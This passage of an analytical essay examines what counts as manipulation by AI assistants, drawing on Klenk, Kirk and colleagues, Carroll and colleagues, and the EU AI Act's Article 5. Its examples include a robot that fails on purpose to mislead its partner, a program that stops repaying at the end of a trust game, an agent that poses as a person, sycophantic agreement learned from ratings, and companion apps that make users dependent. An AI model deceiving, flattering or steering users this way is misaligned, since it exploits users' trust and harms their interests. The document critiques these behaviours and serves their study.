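Klenk instead describes manipulation as influence that is indifferent to giving people reasons. A manipulator wants to be effective and does not choose a method in order to show the other person good reasons. To test a system, Klenk suggests comparing its output with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. If Ana asks about her notice period, an assistant with that aim would quote the clause in her contract. An assistant that instead praises how carefully she reads contracts is using a method that serves some other purpose. This approach works for trained systems that have no intentions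 of their own, but Klenk admits that it might classify every generative AI system as manipulative. It also fits rapport badly, because few people would call a kind word to someone in tears manipulation, even though it gives her no new reasons.

His discussion of shortcuts is more useful for thinking about trust. He cites research which found that people can sensibly rely on recognising a name when the things they recognise tend to rank higher on the quality they are judging. A shortcut is sound as long as its cue goes together with the thing it stands for. This suggests that definitions based on bounded rationality could be repaired by counting influence through a shortcut as manipulation only when the cue is not evidence of reliability.

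### Trust that evidence supports

The repair can be stated with Bayes' rule. Suppose Ana sees a cue c, such as a warm tone or a quoted clause, before she decides whether to accept an answer. Her odds that the answer is right should change by the factor

P(c | answer right) / P(c | answer wrong).

If the assistant is equally warm whether it is right or wrong, its warmth is not evidence of accuracy (the likelihood ratio is 1) and should not change the user's trust. Steering trust counts as manipulation if the system moves trust further than the evidence supports, or fakes the evidence, and does so because this works. That last condition is met if a designer chose the behavior for its effect or if training rewarded the result.

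Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 30 wrong. A user who cannot tell good answers from bad ones accepts 70% of each, or 49 right answers and 21 wrong ones. The developer then makes the assistant warmer without changing its answers, and the user now accepts 85% of each.

| | Plain | Warm | Plain, quoting a clause when it finds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 49 | 59.5 | 63 |
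| Wrong answers accepted | 21 | 25.5 | 9 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 30% | 30% | 12.5% |

The last column shows what happens if the assistant finds a clause that seems to support its answer for 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the user accepts only answers with a clause. The factor for a quoted clause is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so a quoted clause raises the odds that an answer is right from 70:30 to 7:1. The user accepts 72 answers, barely more than with the plain assistant, but fewer than half as many wrong ones. A developer who tracked only how often users accept answers would pick the warm version.

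Warmth does not necessarily leave the user worse off. It adds 10.5 accepted right answers and 4.5 accepted wrong ones, so she loses overall only if a wrong answer harms her more than 2.3 times as much as a right one helps her. She probably comes out ahead on restaurant tips, but a wrong answer about her notice period could cost her a month's rent. Under the repair, the extra trust is unsupported in both cases. This seems right if manipulation can be harmless or even helpful. Klenk leaves open whether manipulation is always wrong, and considers the view that it is a reason against an action that the benefits can sometimes outweigh.

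The revised test works for testimony and charm. Ana's trust in an assistant that has been right for a month passes because it depends on the assistant's record, while charm that carries no information about reliability fails. But peer pressure often makes people go along with advice they still think is bad, and a test of trust doesn't cover those cases.

A system can also mislead users by choosing which true facts to report, as a chatbot did in the model of ideal Bayesian users. An assistant could similarly hide its mistakes, or answer several easy questions well before giving advice on a hard one. An auditor therefore has to examine how the system chooses its replies, as well as whether each reply is accurate.

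Applied this way, the repair classifies most of the trust cases. The robot that lifted the bottles first did not manipulate people, because its successes were real and visible. The simulated robot that dropped bottles on purpose gave its partner false evidence of its ability, which was manipulation. The trust-game program's early repayments suggested a generous character, but its training had led it to stop repaying at the end. The agent that posed as a person misled people about what they were trusting.

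A sycophantic chatbot's agreement also has a factor of 1 if it would agree with anyone. If approval ratings taught the model to agree, gaining trust this way counts as manipulation under the repair. If a researcher's prompt produced the agreement, as in the experiments, the researcher is responsible, but the extra trust is just as unsupported.

### Liking has no accuracy

The repair fails for liking and emotional reliance because they aren't estimates of anything, so there is no accuracy for them to match. Counting liking as warranted whenever the assistant is pleasant wouldn't help, because any pleasant assistant would then pass, including one designed to keep a user from her friends.

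Part of the attachment may rest on false beliefs. If Ana misses the assistant because she thinks it has had a hard day too, the developer has misled her, and the fix is to correct that belief. Correcting it may not remove the attachment, though. Kirk and colleagues retell a story from Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the simple chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was only a program, but after a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room.

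The repair can also cover some effects of liking. Kirk and colleagues cite studies in which people were more inclined to take advice from those they felt close to. If Ana's fondness for her assistant makes her accept more wrong answers, we can measure the extra errors in the same way as before. The repair does not cover the case where Ana judges the assistant's advice well but would miss its company.

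For the rest, socioaffective alignment focuses on the user's life rather than on whether her feelings are accurate. It describes three dilemmas, each linked to a basic psychological need.

The need for competence creates a conflict between what users want now and what they will want later. An assistant can do what Ana wants tonight or push her towards something that will serve her better next year. Kirk and colleagues suggest that it might sometimes add friction, such as a small obstacle before it helps, so that users don't lose their own skills. But a system that obstructs people for their own good could be as manipulative as one that flatters them. Kirk and colleagues add the condition that the user should want this kind of help.

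For Ana to be autonomous, her choices must be her own, even though the relationship keeps changing what she prefers. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to measure, particularly when separating legitimate preference change from undue influence. A definition of manipulation was supposed to provide that distinction, so this dilemma restates the problem more than it solves it.

The need for connection with others creates a dilemma, because AI companionship may relieve loneliness but may also draw people away from each other. Kirk and colleagues note that loneliness and poor relationships often come before strong attachment to AI, which could start a cycle of loneliness and attachment. This dilemma is the easiest to measure, and the three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots measured it by asking about social satisfaction and time spent with other people.

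A researcher can use these dilemmas to decide what to measure, but not how to weigh the results. The warm assistant in the four-week trial improved people's mood but left them sadder at parting, so whether someone approves of it depends on whether they care more about mood or independence.

Kirk and colleagues come closer to a test with their definition of social reward hacking. An AI system does this when it uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in a way that increases its short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, but harms the user's long-term psychological well-being. They think it may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it.

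A researcher would need to show that the system was rewarded for the result and that the user's well-being suffered. On the evidence so far, the warm assistant in the trial does not count as manipulative, because nobody trained its vector on engagement and users' average health did not suffer. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 meets the first condition, since OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings in training, but nobody has measured its effect on users' long-term well-being. The test is usable, but it requires months of user data and an agreed measure of well-being. It also misses an assistant that makes Ana dependent without making her unhappy.

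### Asking the user

Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users what they want to want, for instance how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month, and asking them afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Whether steering counts as manipulation then depends on what users say instead of on a researcher's idea of a good life. They warn that this approach still requires value judgements, because platforms may profit from ignoring the answers and some of the wishes may be unethical to serve.

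Later approval is also less reliable when the relationship itself produced it. If the assistant makes Ana attached and then asks whether she approves, she will say yes, just as she preferred evenings of chat once she was attached in the dynamic-reward example. Klenk describes an extreme version in which an AI system leads people to regard covert influence and trickery as legitimate persuasion. He argues that designers should not change their definition of manipulation to match.

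A user's approval may therefore be weak evidence that an attachment is good for them. In an invented example, half of attachments are good for the user and half are bad. Users approve of 90% of the good ones and, because attachment has shaped their judgement, 80% of the bad ones. If Ana approves, the probability that her attachment is good rises only from 0.50 to 0.45 / 0.85, or 0.53. If she disapproves, the probability that it is bad rises from 0.50 to 0.10 / 0.15, or 0.67. Her disapproval is better evidence than her approval because she disapproves despite the attachment.

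Asking Ana beforehand avoids relying on her judgment after the change has biased it, but depends on whether she can foresee the change. She could agree in advance to an assistant that nags her about Spanish verbs, since she knows what that involves. She is less able to agree to missing the assistant when it is gone, because people are often poor at imagining how they will feel once they are attached. It would also be unfair to let her earlier preferences permanently rule out a change. Friends, teachers and spouses change what people want, and people who are glad of such a change are not always deceived.

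The most useful judgement of whether the rapport is acceptable would come from people who are not yet attached to the assistant and who know how it builds rapport, what it gains from doing so and how earlier users have changed. A developer could compare their judgement with that of attached users who have spent a few weeks without the assistant. If both groups approve, calling the rapport manipulative would require some other reason, such as false claims about the assistant's feelings. If both object, the rapport is hard to defend. If they disagree, asking more users will not settle the matter, and someone has to decide whose judgement counts.

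The companion apps are a clearer case. The people who felt manipulated by the replies to a goodbye had no long relationship with the chatbot, so attachment can't explain much of their judgement. The replies also served the app's interest in keeping them, and they count as manipulation on almost any definition. Complaints are still a limited guide, because people most minded replies that were needy or coercive, and the hint that kept them longest was neither.

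### What Article 5 covers

European law has its own definition of manipulation. Article 5, in the EU AI Act's *Chapter II*, bans two kinds of manipulation, along with other AI practices. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published two days later, explain how the Commission interprets them. The guidelines are not binding, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*. Companies that break the bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

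Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting a person's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". This list is closed, and the European Commission states that it does not cover loneliness, because anyone can be lonely. A vulnerability that grew out of a year of conversations is not due to any of the listed causes either, so the ban would not protect Ana. It could protect a child from a system like the one the guidelines describe, which simulates emotion, encourages unhealthy attachment in children and distorts their understanding of human relationships.

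Article 5(1)(a) does not require membership of a vulnerable group. It applies when four things are true:

- someone sells, supplies or uses the system in the EU;
- the system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- these techniques have the aim or effect of distorting a person's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently;
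- the result is significant harm, or is reasonably likely to be.

The European Commission reads "purposefully" to include cases where a system learned manipulative techniques from its data, or by gaming human feedback, even if no one intended it to. It cites the paper by Carroll and colleagues for the point about learning from data. The ban does not apply if the manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist.

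This wording does not require the vulnerability to predate the first conversation. The European Commission says that exploiting loneliness may fall under Article 5(1)(a), citing a companion app that uses emotional cues to make users dependent, with possible harms such as suicidal behaviour. It also recognises that psychological harm can build up over time. At least on the Commission's reading, the ban can therefore cover a vulnerability that the conversation itself created.

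*Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* is more pessimistic. It uses the term "emergent vulnerabilities" for weaknesses that arise through continued interaction and that nobody could fully specify in advance. It argues that the Act fits badly with harms that develop over time, within a relationship and without clear intent. This is a fair criticism of the closed list in Article 5(1)(b), but it is less convincing for Article 5(1)(a), where the Commission's guidelines drop the need for human intent and allow for slow harm. However, under the same guidelines, authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, which may leave little of this flexibility in practice.

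The ban's focus on decisions makes it harder to apply to rapport. Emotional reliance builds up over many conversations, and there may be no single decision that a court could compare with what the user would otherwise have done. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) raised a related problem with a draft of the law. A system could distort preferences now and change behaviour much later, so the paper proposed that the ban name preferences as well as behaviour. The final text still refers only to behaviour, although the guidelines include effects on how people form opinions and beliefs.

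The threshold of significant harm excludes most of the changes that the trials measured. The European Commission places its second example of a companion app outside the ban. That app uses a human-like design to make users more engaged but is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. The two apps differ more in their results than in their techniques, and the guidelines do not define when attachment becomes unhealthy. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, recommends that the Act clearly recognise psychological damage from dependency without requiring physical harm. The guidelines already accept psychological harm, but Article 5 doesn't mention dependency.

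Consent also matters. The European Commission considers it acceptable for a language-learning system to use subliminal techniques if the system is open about them and users freely agree. The Commission does not explain how to judge consent that users give or renew after becoming attached to a system.

Suppose an assistant spends a year becoming the first thing Ana turns to after a bad day, then uses her fear of losing the assistant to sell her an investment that wipes out her savings. Article 5(1)(a) could apply, because the assistant used a technique that led her to a decision she would not otherwise have made, and that decision caused a serious loss. If the assistant sells her nothing, but she stays in more often and feels low when she closes the app, an authority would struggle to identify either the decision or the significant harm.
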